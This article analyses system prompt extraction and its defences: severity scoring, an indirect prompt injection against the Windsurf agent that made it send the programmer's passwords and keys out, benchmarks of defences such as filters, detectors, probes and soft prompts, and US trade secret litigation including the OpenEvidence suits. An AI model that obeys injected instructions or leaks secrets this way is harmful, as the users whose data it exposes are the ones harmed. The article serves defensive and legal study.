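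*C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity (the attacker can change data or behaviour) and availability. Each is 0 for no loss and 0.56 for a high one. *E* measures how easy the attack is. Alshehri scored an attack from a neighbouring network that causes a high loss of confidentiality and no other loss, which gives 3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44, rounded up to 6.5. An attack that can come from anywhere on the internet and also causes a high loss of integrity scores 5.18 + 3.89 = 9.07, rounded up to 9.1.

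The lower score thus counts only the loss of a secret, while settings like those behind the higher score also count a failed control. Alshehri's description fits the higher score better because it includes denial of service and takeover of the service's logic, neither of which affects the 6.5.

A prompt can still help an attacker by describing an application's tools. In Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, a security researcher describes reading the system prompt of Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to look for tools worth attacking. One tool could open web pages without asking the user. The researcher then hid instructions in a source code file. When a programmer asked the agent to analyse that file, the agent read the passwords and keys stored on the programmer's computer and sent them out in a request for a web page.

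The original account gives the leaked prompt a smaller role than Yang and colleagues do, who present the case as an attack that exploited leaked prompt logic. The researcher used the prompt to decide where to look, but the theft worked through indirect prompt injection and a tool that needed no approval. The researcher recommends asking the user before the tool contacts an untrusted site, or limiting it to a list of trusted ones, and does not suggest hiding the prompt. Google's programming editor Antigravity inherited the same flaw, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. An attacker who had read about Windsurf could have tried the tool in Antigravity without extracting its prompt.

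## What defences achieve and what they cost

The Lisbon agency could try to protect its commission rates in four ways. It could tell the assistant never to mention them. It could have software check customers' messages and the assistant's answers for signs of extraction. If the rates were in the system prompt, the company running the model could replace the prompt with numbers that steer the model but contain no readable text. Or the agency could delete the commission column before uploading the spreadsheet. Only deletion protects the rates regardless of what the model does, but a builder can't delete text the model needs.

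| Approach | Who can apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to keep the secret | Builder | Almost nothing, but the model may not comply |
| Check messages or answers | Whoever controls the traffic, usually the platform operator | False alarms and delay |
| Change how the prompt is represented | Whoever runs the model | Training for each prompt, and often worse answers |
| Keep the secret away from the model | Builder or platform operator | Engineering work and fewer features |

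### Seven defences compared

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, LeakBench, to measure how much leakage a defence prevents and how much it damages the application. It has 50 system prompts from public collections, with about 100 ordinary questions for each. It also has 200 extraction requests for each of three small open models: Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral. The requests came from online communities, earlier research and PLeak's automated search.

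GPT-4.1 graded the results from 1 to 10 for leakage and for usefulness. A higher leakage score meant that the model's reply matched the true prompt more closely. A higher usefulness score meant that the model's answer to an ordinary question was more relevant and followed the system prompt more closely.

| Defence | Leakage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Added text (four methods) | 5.3 to 7.1 | 6.0 to 7.6 |
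| Output detection (PromptKeeper) | 2.5 to 5.9 | 4.0 to 5.6 |
| Learned soft prompts (PromptObfuscation and SysVec) | 1.1 to 2.0 | 4.0 to 5.3 |

The four defences that add text use rare words around the prompt, a long meaningless prefix before it, a decoy prompt beside it, or an instruction limiting how much the model may quote. They left the applications working fairly well but allowed a lot of leakage. A defence would have an average leakage score of 5.5 if half the requests extracted the whole prompt and the other half extracted nothing.

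Soft prompts almost stopped the leaks, but usefulness was roughly two to three points lower than with added text. With PromptKeeper, usefulness was about as low as with soft prompts, and leakage was generally between that of soft prompts and added text. Its leakage score was about 2.5 on Llama-2 and Mistral but 5.9 on Llama-3.1, where it was no better than some of the added text.

All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. In October 2026 tests by Serpa and colleagues, newer commercial models protected a planted code with no defence other than an instruction, so added text probably works better on them than these scores suggest.

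### Asking the model to keep a secret

A more detailed instruction can help a little. Zheng and colleagues wrote one that listed known extraction methods and told the model how to respond to them. Across four commercial models, a simple instruction lowered the average similarity between the recovered text and the true prompt from 0.72 to 0.68, and the detailed one lowered it to 0.59. The detailed instruction reduced similarity most on GPT-5.2 (by 22%) and least on Claude Opus 4.5 (by 16%). Two texts on the same subject can score fairly high on this measure without sharing a secret, so a score of 0.59 doesn't mean that 59% of the prompt leaked.

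Li and colleagues found a larger effect when they counted key terms. Their program ExtraHerO recovered 50% of a prompt's key terms from GPT-4o without an added instruction and 15% with one. Similarity fell much less, from 81 to 73 out of 100. The attacker still learned roughly what the application did but missed most of the details. The researchers did not design any of their attacks to get around an instruction, and an attacker who did might recover more. The instruction did nothing to stop PRSA, which infers prompts from ordinary answers, although PRSA recovered few key terms with or without it.

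Another variant places instructions both before and after the system prompt. In tests by Das and colleagues on Gemma-2, extraction succeeded 19% to 68% of the time with this arrangement, compared with 65% to 75% with a single instruction. On GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, it succeeded at most 1% of the time with either arrangement. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the placement of the instruction.

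Adding an instruction takes little effort, so a builder has few reasons to leave it out. The instruction may also count towards the reasonable secrecy measures that trade secret law requires.

### One sentence, different results

A defensive instruction that protects one application may fail in another on the same platform. Shen and colleagues took three defensive instructions they had found in GPTs that resisted file downloads. They combined each with three public system prompts to make nine new GPTs, and built three more that each contained one instruction alone. They uploaded four test files to each GPT and tried to download them through the code sandbox.

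| System prompt | Files leaked with instruction 1 | With instruction 2 | With instruction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Instruction 2 protected every file when the GPT had system prompt A and none when it had B or C. Instruction 1 worked only when there was no system prompt. Instruction 3 was the most effective, probably because it explicitly prohibited downloading and copying files.

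Chance could explain some of the pattern, since each GPT had only four files and a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The all-or-nothing results still show that the Lisbon agency could not safely copy a sentence from another GPT. It would have to test the sentence with its own prompt, and again whenever the platform changed the model.

### Checking the answers

An output filter compares each answer with the system prompt before the user sees it. Das and colleagues tested a version that blocks any answer that contains the whole prompt or shares too long a run of words with it. It reduced successful extraction to between 0% and 2% of attempts on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but as many as 32% still succeeded in one test on Llama-3. These attacks asked for an exact copy of the prompt, which is the easiest leak for such a filter to catch. A user who asks for the prompt in translation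 or with its words reversed may get past it.

PromptKeeper tries to catch less obvious leaks by measuring how probable the model finds its own answer. For an answer of *T* tokens, it calculates the average log-likelihood:

*ℓ* = (1/*T*) × Σ<sub>t</sub> log *P*(*r*<sub>t</sub> | everything before *r*<sub>t</sub>)

The software compares this number with the usual range for harmless answers. If the number is outside that range, the software discards the answer and generates another using a dummy prompt.

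PromptKeeper relies on harmless answers having similar scores. Yang and colleagues found that these scores varied widely because real applications answer all sorts of questions. PromptKeeper therefore flagged many good answers and replaced them with worse ones. For example, a customer who asked the Lisbon assistant an unusual question might get a reply from a model without the agency's instructions.

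Any filter that reads complete answers also causes delay, because the platform can't display the words as the model produces them.

### Checking what users type

Software can also screen messages for extraction attempts before they reach the model. General prompt-injection detectors may be unsuitable for this. DataSentinel, a leading detector, caught only 38.3% of LeakBench's extraction requests. It looks for text that diverts a model to a different task, whereas many extraction requests ask the model to repeat what it has read.

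*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for these attacks called AdvGuard. It first scores each message on its own, then links it to the most similar earlier message in the session if the two are similar enough. Attackers who keep rewording a request tend to produce a large group of linked messages, but so do customers who keep revising an itinerary. A small neural network examines the pattern of links to tell the two apart.

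AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary messages in traffic where one message in ten was an attack. When the researchers placed it in front of four open models and attacked them with PLeak and LeakAgent, the models leaked the whole prompt in at most 9% of cases. AdvGuard took about 33 milliseconds per message.

A false alarm rate of 3.4% per message adds up over a conversation. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in ten messages is 1 − 0.966<sup>10</sup>, or about 29%. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be about 10%. AdvGuard's rate was below 1% in most of the mixed-traffic tests.

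AdvGuard starts analysing links only when a group contains 30 messages. Many extractions need just one or two, and against those it relies entirely on scoring single messages. It doesn't cover attackers who spread their messages over several accounts. But it needs no access to the model or the system prompt, so a builder that runs an assistant on its own website could use it.

### Predicting a leak before the answer

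A company that runs the model can check its internal computations for signs that it is about to reveal its prompt. As a model reads its input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the hidden states at the end of the input, before the model has produced any text, predict such a leak.

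They combined 212 system prompts with 44 extraction requests, making 9,328 cases, and ran each case 16 times with random word choice and once without. If any reply leaked the main contents, even in translation or code, they labelled the case a leak. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on three open models:

*ŷ* = σ(*W* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of numbers taken from the model, *W* contains a weight for each number, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a predicted probability. Training changes only *W* and *b*.

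The researchers measured the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen leaking case higher than a randomly chosen non-leaking one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored between 0.90 and 0.96, and between 0.90 and 0.94 when neither the system prompts nor the requests were in their training data. This is good evidence that the probes had learned more than the wording of particular attacks.

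The next test used requests for translated or encoded prompts, mixed with ordinary questions, on a model called Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Method | Leaks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching, loose threshold | 65.9% | 92.4% |
| Word matching, strict threshold | 45.1% | 100% |
| A second language model checks the answer | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Probe | 89.1% | 91.0% |

The probe offered the best balance, and it needed little computation because it ran before the model had written an answer. But its 91% precision would fall sharply in normal use, where leaks would be much rarer than the 21% of cases in this test. The figures imply that the probe flagged about 2.3% of the cases that did not leak. Among 10,000 messages with only ten successful extraction requests, the same rates would produce nine correct alarms and about 235 false ones. A platform could reasonably use such an alarm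 to trigger a closer check, but blocking every flagged message would affect far more customers than attackers.

The researchers call the signal an "intent" to leak. A probe shows that the hidden-state values are associated with later leaks, but it doesn't establish what they represent or whether they cause the leaks. OpenAI could use a probe on a custom GPT, but the Lisbon agency could not, because the agency cannot see the hidden states.

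### Replacing the prompt with numbers

A soft prompt replaces the readable text with vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before processing it. These vectors need not correspond to any word, whereas an ordinary prompt can use only the vectors for words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary.

To make one for the Lisbon assistant, the platform operator would start with arbitrary vectors and a set of sample questions. A program runs the model on a question twice, once with the original five sentences and once with the vectors in their place, and measures how far the answers differ. It then calculates how changing each number in the vectors would reduce the difference, adjusts the numbers slightly and moves to another question. The model's own parameters do not change, so the operator can keep using the model for other applications. After many rounds,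 the operator replaces the five sentences in the input with the vectors.

PromptObfuscation follows this approach. SysVec inserts its vectors into the model's middle layers instead. Either way, the model no longer receives sentences it could copy.

The weakness is that the sample questions may not cover every rule in the prompt. If none of them is a request for a price without a date, the vectors may never encode the agency's rule about dates. Yang and colleagues attribute the low usefulness scores to such gaps, since real prompts contain many rules that apply only occasionally.

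They also offer a mathematical reason why replacing a whole prompt is harder to train than adding something to it. If a soft prompt has *k* vectors of *d* numbers each, and the numbers range from −*R* to *R* with differences smaller than η having no effect, then representing every prompt in a set *S* requires:

*kd* ≥ log |*S*| / log(2*R*/η)

This limit is easy to satisfy. If each number can take 16 distinguishable values, 375 numbers are enough to represent every possible prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and a single vector in Llama-2 has 4,096 numbers. The poor results therefore can't be due to lack of space, and are more likely due to the gaps in the sample questions.

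### AREA

Yang and colleagues designed AREA to avoid replacing the prompt. It keeps the original text, adds a defensive instruction containing a fixed refusal sentence, and inserts a short soft prompt, *s*, after the instruction:

*p* ⊕ *p*<sub>def</sub> ⊕ *s* ⊕ *q*

The soft prompt, eight vectors by default, is meant to counter attention drift, the shift of the model's attention from the defensive instruction towards the user's request. Training looks for the *s* that minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

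λ<sub>t</sub>*L*<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>b</sub>*L*<sub>b</sub> + λ<sub>u</sub>*L*<sub>u</sub>

The attention penalty, *L*<sub>t</sub>, is −log(*A*<sub>def</sub> / *A*<sub>usr</sub>), where *A*<sub>def</sub> and *A*<sub>usr</sub> are the average attention that the reply's first token places on the defensive instruction and on the user's message. The penalty is 0.69 if the instruction gets half as much attention as the message, 0 if they get the same amount, and −0.69 if the instruction gets twice as much.

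*L*<sub>b</sub> is high when the model is unlikely to answer an extraction request with the refusal sentence. *L*<sub>u</sub> is high when the soft prompt and the instruction change the model's answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers left out *L*<sub>u</sub>, the model produced incoherent text. Training needed only 200 ordinary questions and 20 extraction requests.

On LeakBench, AREA scored 1.4 to 2.1 for leakage and 6.3 to 7.1 for usefulness. It leaked almost as little as the earlier soft prompts and gave much better answers. The researchers report a usability gain of over 33% against PromptObfuscation and SysVec. Usability combines the usefulness score with another 1-to-10 score for how closely the answers match those of an undefended model. On Llama-3.1, the two scores average 7.00 for AREA and 5.25 for PromptObfuscation, a gain of 33%, and the other comparisons give gains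 of 39% to 45%. These percentages are rough because the scales start at 1. AREA scored 0.4 to 0.8 points lower for usefulness than a plain defensive instruction.

The researchers also tried AREA on three working agents: one with a short persona, one with a long list of rules and one that searched documents. With AREA, all three performed about as well as without a defence, while PromptObfuscation made the last two perform worse. The agents' software could not accept soft prompts, so the researchers converted them into ordinary tokens.

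On Llama-3.1, requests written to exploit AREA's design leaked no more than ordinary extraction requests. They scored 1.0 to 1.3 for leakage, compared with 1.4 for ordinary requests. Without a defence, the same requests scored 6.1 to 7.5. A longer attack used a language model to improve its requests over 100 rounds. The replies to its best attempts, mostly paraphrases, reached a similarity of about 0.67 to the true prompt, close to the 0.68 that ordinary requests averaged against a plain defensive instruction. The researchers chose these attempts by comparing the replies with the true prompt, which a real attacker could not do, though an attacker might still recognise a good paraphrase.

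AREA also requires access that most builders don't have. Training uses the model's internal attention and parameters, and the finished vectors have to be fed directly into the model. A builder who uses GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's API can do neither. The operator must also train a new soft prompt for each system prompt, which took about nine minutes on one high-end Nvidia chip for these small models. At that rate, a store of 100,000 applications would need 15,000 chip-hours, and larger models would need more. The operator would have to repeat the work when a builder edited a prompt or the platform changed models. Retraining the model itself, which Agarwal and colleagues tried on an open model in 2024, would avoid separate soft prompts but affect every other product that uses the model.

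### Protection that does not depend on the model

A builder or platform can avoid relying on the model by controlling what reaches it and what its tools may do. Suppose hotel managers can log in to the Lisbon assistant to check their own commission. The file search could first remove every row that the logged-in manager has no right to see, then look for relevant rows among the rest. The response would be:

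*r* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*p* ⊕ *d*<sub>u</sub> ⊕ *q*)

Here *d*<sub>u</sub> contains only passages that user *u* may read. The model can't copy a competitor's commission from this input, however the manager words the question, because the input doesn't contain it. This works only if the software takes the user's identity from the login. If the model inferred the identity from the chat, a manager could claim to work for the agency.

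Keeping the booking password in a separate program protects it in the same way, but that program needs its own limits. If it can cancel any booking, a user may persuade the model to cancel someone else's without seeing the password. A server should therefore check that the person making each request has the right to perform that action. After hearing from Yang and colleagues, some developers removed personal information from their prompts and revoked exposed credentials. These repairs were sensible but did not add such checks.

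Access checks must cover every route to the data. OpenAI's check on file downloads failed because users could copy a file in the sandbox and download the copy. Shen and colleagues also recommend filtering data on the server, so that the user's browser never receives file contents that the page doesn't display.

Builders can block some extraction methods by switching off tools. In the same study, no GPT without Code Interpreter leaked an original file. However, without this tool the assistant can't use code to run calculations or analyse a spreadsheet. This is a serious limitation for an assistant that analyses accounts, though a minor one for an assistant that recommends hotels. Even with the tool off, the model can still quote a file in the chat.

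To counter the hidden messages that exposed the smallest files first, the researchers suggest uploading about 100,000 tokens of random text so that the real files exceed the limit. This would not protect the Lisbon spreadsheet. A GPT can have 20 files, which leaves room for 18 decoys, and each decoy would have to be smaller than the spreadsheet's 5,000 tokens to come before it. The decoys would therefore total less than 90,000 tokens, so the spreadsheet would still fit under the limit, although the much larger walking guide would not.

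None of these measures can hide information that a user is entitled to receive. If every customer may ask for any room rate, a rival can collect the rates one at a time. The agency could limit the number of questions per account, but the rival could open more accounts or collect the rates more slowly.

These measures also can't hide instructions that the model needs, though a builder can sometimes reduce what it needs. The Lisbon agency could have ordinary software choose and rank the hotels, then give the model the ranked list without the commissions or the rule about partners. A customer who extracted the whole prompt would then find neither. But anyone who asked about enough towns could notice that the same hotels always came first.

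## Whether a system prompt can be a trade secret and extraction misappropriation

A builder who cannot stop a model from revealing its instructions may still be able to sue the person who extracted them. The obvious starting point is trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information that a business keeps secret, without registration. It does not protect against a competitor who works the secret out by fair means. The Lisbon agency would have to prove both that its prompt legally qualified as a trade secret and that a rival obtained it wrongfully.

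### The statute and the owner's argument

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court, and most states have similar laws. Under the definition in section 1839 of title 18 of the US Code, almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it "through proper means".

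A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it. Disclosing or using such a secret without consent is also misappropriation. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaching a duty to maintain secrecy or inducing someone else to do so. The Act excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and "any other lawful means of acquisition" from improper means.

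Applied to extraction, the owner's argument has five premises:

1. The prompt has economic value because it is secret.
2. The owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. Competitors could not readily ascertain it by proper means.
4. The defendant actually acquired it.
5. The defendant used improper means.

Premises 1 to 3 make the prompt a trade secret, and premises 4 and 5 make the extraction misappropriation. The owner needs all five.

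### The OpenEvidence cases

Three lawsuits came close to testing this argument. OpenEvidence, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs a chatbot that answers medical questions from published research. The public could ask it two questions a week. Healthcare providers could ask unlimited questions after registering with a National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number the US government assigns them.

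On 26 February 2025 OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a competitor in Montreal, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie. According to its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Mullie registered in September 2024 with the identifier of a medical professional in Florida. On 9 November he allegedly sent dozens of messages meant to extract the system prompt, many of them disguised as medical questions. OpenEvidence also sued for computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protections, breach of contract and unfair competition.

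In June 2025 OpenEvidence filed similar suits against Veracity Health and Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors. According to the news report *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's director of AI had impersonated a gastroenterologist and asked the chatbot to recite its rules.

Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case on 16 June. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes the incident as a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway's lawyers also wrote that OpenEvidence's technical lead had falsely registered as a doctor on Pathway's service.

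In August Doximity announced that it was buying Pathway. On 21 August OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint against Pathway, alleging an "elaborate conspiracy" to steal OpenEvidence's technology, according to Perko's *Trade Secrets and AI*. In September Doximity asked the court to dismiss OpenEvidence's case against it, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. Doximity also sued OpenEvidence, accusing it of promoting itself with false claims, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*.

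OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit without prejudice on 23 October 2025, leaving it free to sue again. It said it was more efficient to pursue the same allegations in another suit, presumably the one against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). Eight days later, its lawyers told a California court that it had settled with Veracity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). The Doximity dispute lasted another year before it was settled (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

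OpenEvidence dropped a trade secret claim, but published accounts make it hard to tell in which case. It was probably the claim against Doximity, dropped some time after Doximity's September motion. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm briefing by Bush and Gray, describes the claim as part of the Doximity case but cites the Pathway case number. Its other citations fit Doximity. It cites the amended complaint as entry 38 on the court's docket, but the June memorandum in the Pathway case was already entry 50, so an amended complaint filed in August could not have been entry 38 there. It also cites paragraphs 59 and 60 of the original complaint for the extraction requests, but in the Pathway complaint those paragraphs concern terms of use and staff confidentiality agreements. In October, Bloomberg Law was still calling the Pathway case a trade secrets suit.

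No judge appears to have ruled on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret or whether extracting one is misappropriation. OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit five days before Pathway's response to the amended complaint was due. Bush and Gray, writing after May 2026, state that no court had definitively decided the question. By then, the Doximity case was on hold for mediation. The cases show what each side argued, but they are not precedents.

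### Value from secrecy

OpenEvidence called its prompt a "crown jewel" and the product of years of investment and testing. It also mentioned that investors valued the company at $1 billion. That valuation is weak evidence of the prompt's value, because the company also has a specialised model, partnerships with medical journals and a large following among doctors.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought the claims of damage were exaggerated. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), he described system prompts as "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model". If he is right, a competitor could write an equally good prompt, so it would gain little from reading someone else's.

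The owner can reply that prompts vary in how much a competitor would gain from reading them, and that this gain is what counts, even though it can differ from how useful the text is to its owner. The Lisbon assistant's rule about short answers is useful to the agency, but a rival would learn nothing from it. The rule about partner hotels reveals a business strategy. A long, carefully tested prompt would have a better claim to trade secret status than either rule. The statute also counts potential value, so the owner does not have to show that anyone has profited yet.

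Pathway Medical's narrower objection was that OpenEvidence had described its prompt in metaphors, such as "brain" and "blueprint", and had not disclosed the contents to the judge even under seal. Federal courts in Massachusetts expect a description of the secret that a lay person can understand. The vague description was a serious problem for OpenEvidence's complaint, but another owner could avoid it by filing the prompt under seal and marking the parts not found in ordinary prompts.

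Pathway also pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts. This shows that prompts are not inherently secret, but publishing one company's prompts does not disclose another's.

### Reasonable measures

OpenEvidence said that only a handful of employees could see the prompt and that all staff signed confidentiality agreements. It also said that it encrypted its code, trained the model to resist extraction, prohibited extraction in its terms of use and banned accounts that attempted it.

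The staff agreements and encryption protect against a dishonest employee or a server breach, but not against extraction through the chat window, where the main protection was the model's tendency to refuse. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, asks in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* whether precautions can be reasonable when the company has released the product to the whole medical profession and the general public. She told Bloomberg Law that releasing a product to the public with a ban on reverse engineering should not be enough to create a trade secret.

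Courts look at all the circumstances and do not require perfect security. The lawyer Fabio Marino told Bloomberg Law that juries generally sympathise with owners who made a credible effort. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara, expects that a court will eventually find that a developer "did enough, even though someone can cleverly get around" its defences.

Whether precautions are reasonable should depend partly on the available alternatives. A builder has no reliable way to hide instructions that the model must read, so a defensive instruction, a filter and some monitoring may be all that one can reasonably ask. But the agency could have deleted the commission column before uploading the spreadsheet. A court could reasonably expect such an easy precaution, so the column might fail this test even though it is worth more than the prompt.

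### Readily ascertainable by proper means

Software companies have long sold programs to the public while keeping the source code secret, because customers receive a compiled version from which the source is hard to recover. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers, Gershenson and Pope (2026) compare a system prompt to source code but note that a language model, unlike a compiled program, is meant to give full and helpful answers.

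Measured leak rates support this objection. In tests by Wu and colleagues, about 80% of top-ranked custom GPTs disclosed such information after one basic request, so it looks readily ascertainable.

The owner can answer that, under the statute, ease of extraction matters only if the means are *proper*. As Gershenson and Pope observe, protection may depend on whether the technique is proper. Premises 3 and 5 therefore tend to be true or false together. If asking the model is a proper way to learn its prompt, a prompt that it readily reveals is not a trade secret; otherwise, it may still be one.

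An owner also weakens its claim to secrecy if it stresses how simple the attack was. Bush and Gray report that Doximity used OpenEvidence's own pleading against it, quoting an allegation that "any member of the public could easily" get the information by asking. Pathway's account creates the opposite problem for the owner. If the chatbot refused every request, its prompt was hard to obtain, which supports secrecy, but Pathway acquired nothing. The owner's case is strongest when the application refuses ordinary requests and reveals its prompt only after deceit or unusual effort.

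### Whether the defendant acquired anything

OpenEvidence alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway Medical had obtained the prompt "in whole or in fragments", meaning that it suspected this but could not show it. It suggested that Pathway may have used accounts under false names. Pathway replied that the complaint described only attempts, which are not misappropriation under the statute.

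This was probably the weakest part of OpenEvidence's case. The company had the true prompt and a log of Mullie's messages, so it could have compared the chatbot's replies with the prompt. It attached examples of the messages to its complaint, but not the replies. Its best answer was that the Act allows injunctions against threatened as well as actual misappropriation, and it pleaded both. An injunction would prevent future extraction but would not compensate the company for a loss that had not happened.

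xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging former xAI employees to steal its trade secrets. The judge found no misconduct by OpenAI in the allegations and gave xAI a chance to amend them (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). The judge later dismissed the case for lack of a link between OpenAI and the secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI ever received or used the stolen material. The case concerned departing employees, but an extraction claim would need the same connection between the defendant and the secret.

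The builder of a custom GPT would find misappropriation harder to prove because they cannot see users' conversations, and would probably need a court order for OpenAI's logs. A reply that looks like the prompt might be invented, in which case the user has acquired no secret. But a paraphrase of the real prompt could be enough to count as acquiring the secret, because trade secret law protects information, not wording.

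### Precedents on improper means

Bush and Gray think existing authority favours treating prompt injection as misappropriation. They rely mainly on three appeal court decisions, none of which involved a language model.

In *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers photographed an unfinished DuPont chemical plant from the air. They flew in public airspace and did not trespass, but the Fifth Circuit held that the flight was improper because it fell below accepted standards of "commercial morality". The court condemned taking a secret by devious means when defences against such means "are not reasonably available".

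This reasoning fits task logic, which the builder cannot hide from the model, better than it fits the commission column, which the agency could have fully protected but didn't. Goldman pointed out to Bloomberg Law that aerial photography was expensive in 1970, whereas today anyone can look at a site on Google Earth. A method that seemed devious when few people could use it may come to seem ordinary. Defendants can also make an argument from the Act's exclusion of "any other lawful means of acquisition", which was unavailable to the photographers in DuPont because the decision predates the Act by 46 years.

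In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor used a bot to copy insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the bot collected far more than a person could have gathered by hand. The Eleventh Circuit held that copying on this scale could be improper even if no other law prohibited it. It added that a method does not become proper just because the owner protected the secret poorly.

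Bush and Gray apply *Compulife* to system prompts, but it seems a better match for knowledge files. The problem in that case was the volume of data, whereas one message can extract a whole prompt. A rival who ran a program to ask the Lisbon assistant for every room rate on every date would be much closer to the bot in *Compulife*. The complete collection of rates might be a secret even though any customer could get each one.

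In *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999), a competitor used deception to get a copy of Alcatel's operating software, then used it to work out secrets in the company's hardware. The competitor called this reverse engineering, but the Fifth Circuit disagreed because of how it had obtained the software. The decision supports an owner whose opponent lied to get an account, but gives less support against someone with a genuine account who phrased a question cleverly.

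It is also unclear whether a user can deceive a model in the legal sense. "Misrepresentation" normally means making a false statement that someone relies on. If a user falsely claims to be the application's developer, only a program has responded to the claim. The owner could argue that the program stands in for the company, as a ticket barrier does, and that lying to it is lying to the company. A plain request for the prompt contains no false statement, so it is hard to call it misrepresentation.

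### The reverse engineering defence

Grimmelmann told Bloomberg Law that extracting system prompts is "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering" and something of a competitive sport. His description helps defendants because reverse engineering is lawful under the Act, and because a practice that many people follow openly is hard to describe as a breach of commercial morality.

The defence that prompt extraction is common practice has limits, because many of the people who do it are researchers and hobbyists who publish what they find. Courts could judge a competitor differently if it extracts a prompt secretly to improve its own product. Pathway's evidence that OpenEvidence's staff had also used false credentials is more relevant, since it concerns the behaviour of competitors in the same market, but it relates to access to Pathway's product and does not show that anyone tried to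 extract a prompt.

Whether extraction counts as reverse engineering is also open to dispute. The US Supreme Court recognised in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) that trade secret law does not prevent discovery by fair and honest means. The usual example is a buyer who takes a machine apart. Bush and Gray argue that reverse engineering means working backwards from a finished product by one's own effort, whereas an extractor gets the system to output the secret. In an article for Law Bulletin Media (2025), the lawyers Jennifer Kenedy and Jorden Rutledge say it is unclear whether extraction is more like dismantling a machine or breaking in to steal the blueprints.

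Asking an assistant for its system prompt does not quite fit the description of either reverse engineering or breaking in. The Lisbon agency's customers never possess the assistant as a buyer possesses a machine, because the prompt stays on the platform's servers. But they do not break into anything, since they get the text by asking a question that the service allowed. Reverse engineering seems to describe inferring the prompt from ordinary answers better than it describes asking for the text.

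OpenEvidence accepted part of this distinction. In its complaint, it described testing a competitor's chatbot as normal practice, like a drinks company buying and tasting a rival's soda, and compared prompt injection to sneaking into the factory for the recipe.

Showing that someone broke the terms of use may not be enough to prove misappropriation. The statute refers to breaching a duty "to maintain secrecy", which is narrower than breaking any promise made to a website. Hrdy doubts that mass-market terms, which users accept without negotiation, impose such a duty. A federal court in California held in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012) that breaking terms of service does not turn reverse engineering into improper means. But Hrdy notes that some courts have treated accessing a website in knowing violation of its terms as improper by definition. An owner's chances of winning may therefore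 depend on where it sues.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the Lisbon agency keeps its prompt private, and a customer with an ordinary account asks the assistant for its instructions. The assistant prints all five sentences. The customer did not lie or use any special technique. Marino thinks a defendant with legitimate access who simply asked the right questions could argue that there was no misappropriation. Gershenson and Pope think whatever such a user learns could well count as readily ascertainable. The agency would probably lose under US law, and a defensive instruction that failed at the first request would not help it much.

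If a rival agency asked the same question under its own name, the legal result should be the same, because liability depends on the means used and not on who used them. A false name changes the means, but it might make little difference on a service open to everyone, since the rival could have asked the same question without lying. The owner would have to show that it would have blocked a known competitor. The owner's case is strongest if the service admitted only licensed travel agents and the rival got in with someone else's licence number, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means and *Alcatel* provides a precedent.

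The Pathway facts fall between these two. Mullie allegedly used another person's identifier, but Pathway Medical said he was a licensed doctor in Canada and had registered under his real name. Pathway also argued that he could have typed the same messages into the public version. At two questions a week, two dozen messages would have taken 12 weeks, so the identifier at least saved time. It also gave him access to the company's most powerful model, which may have had a different prompt from the public one.

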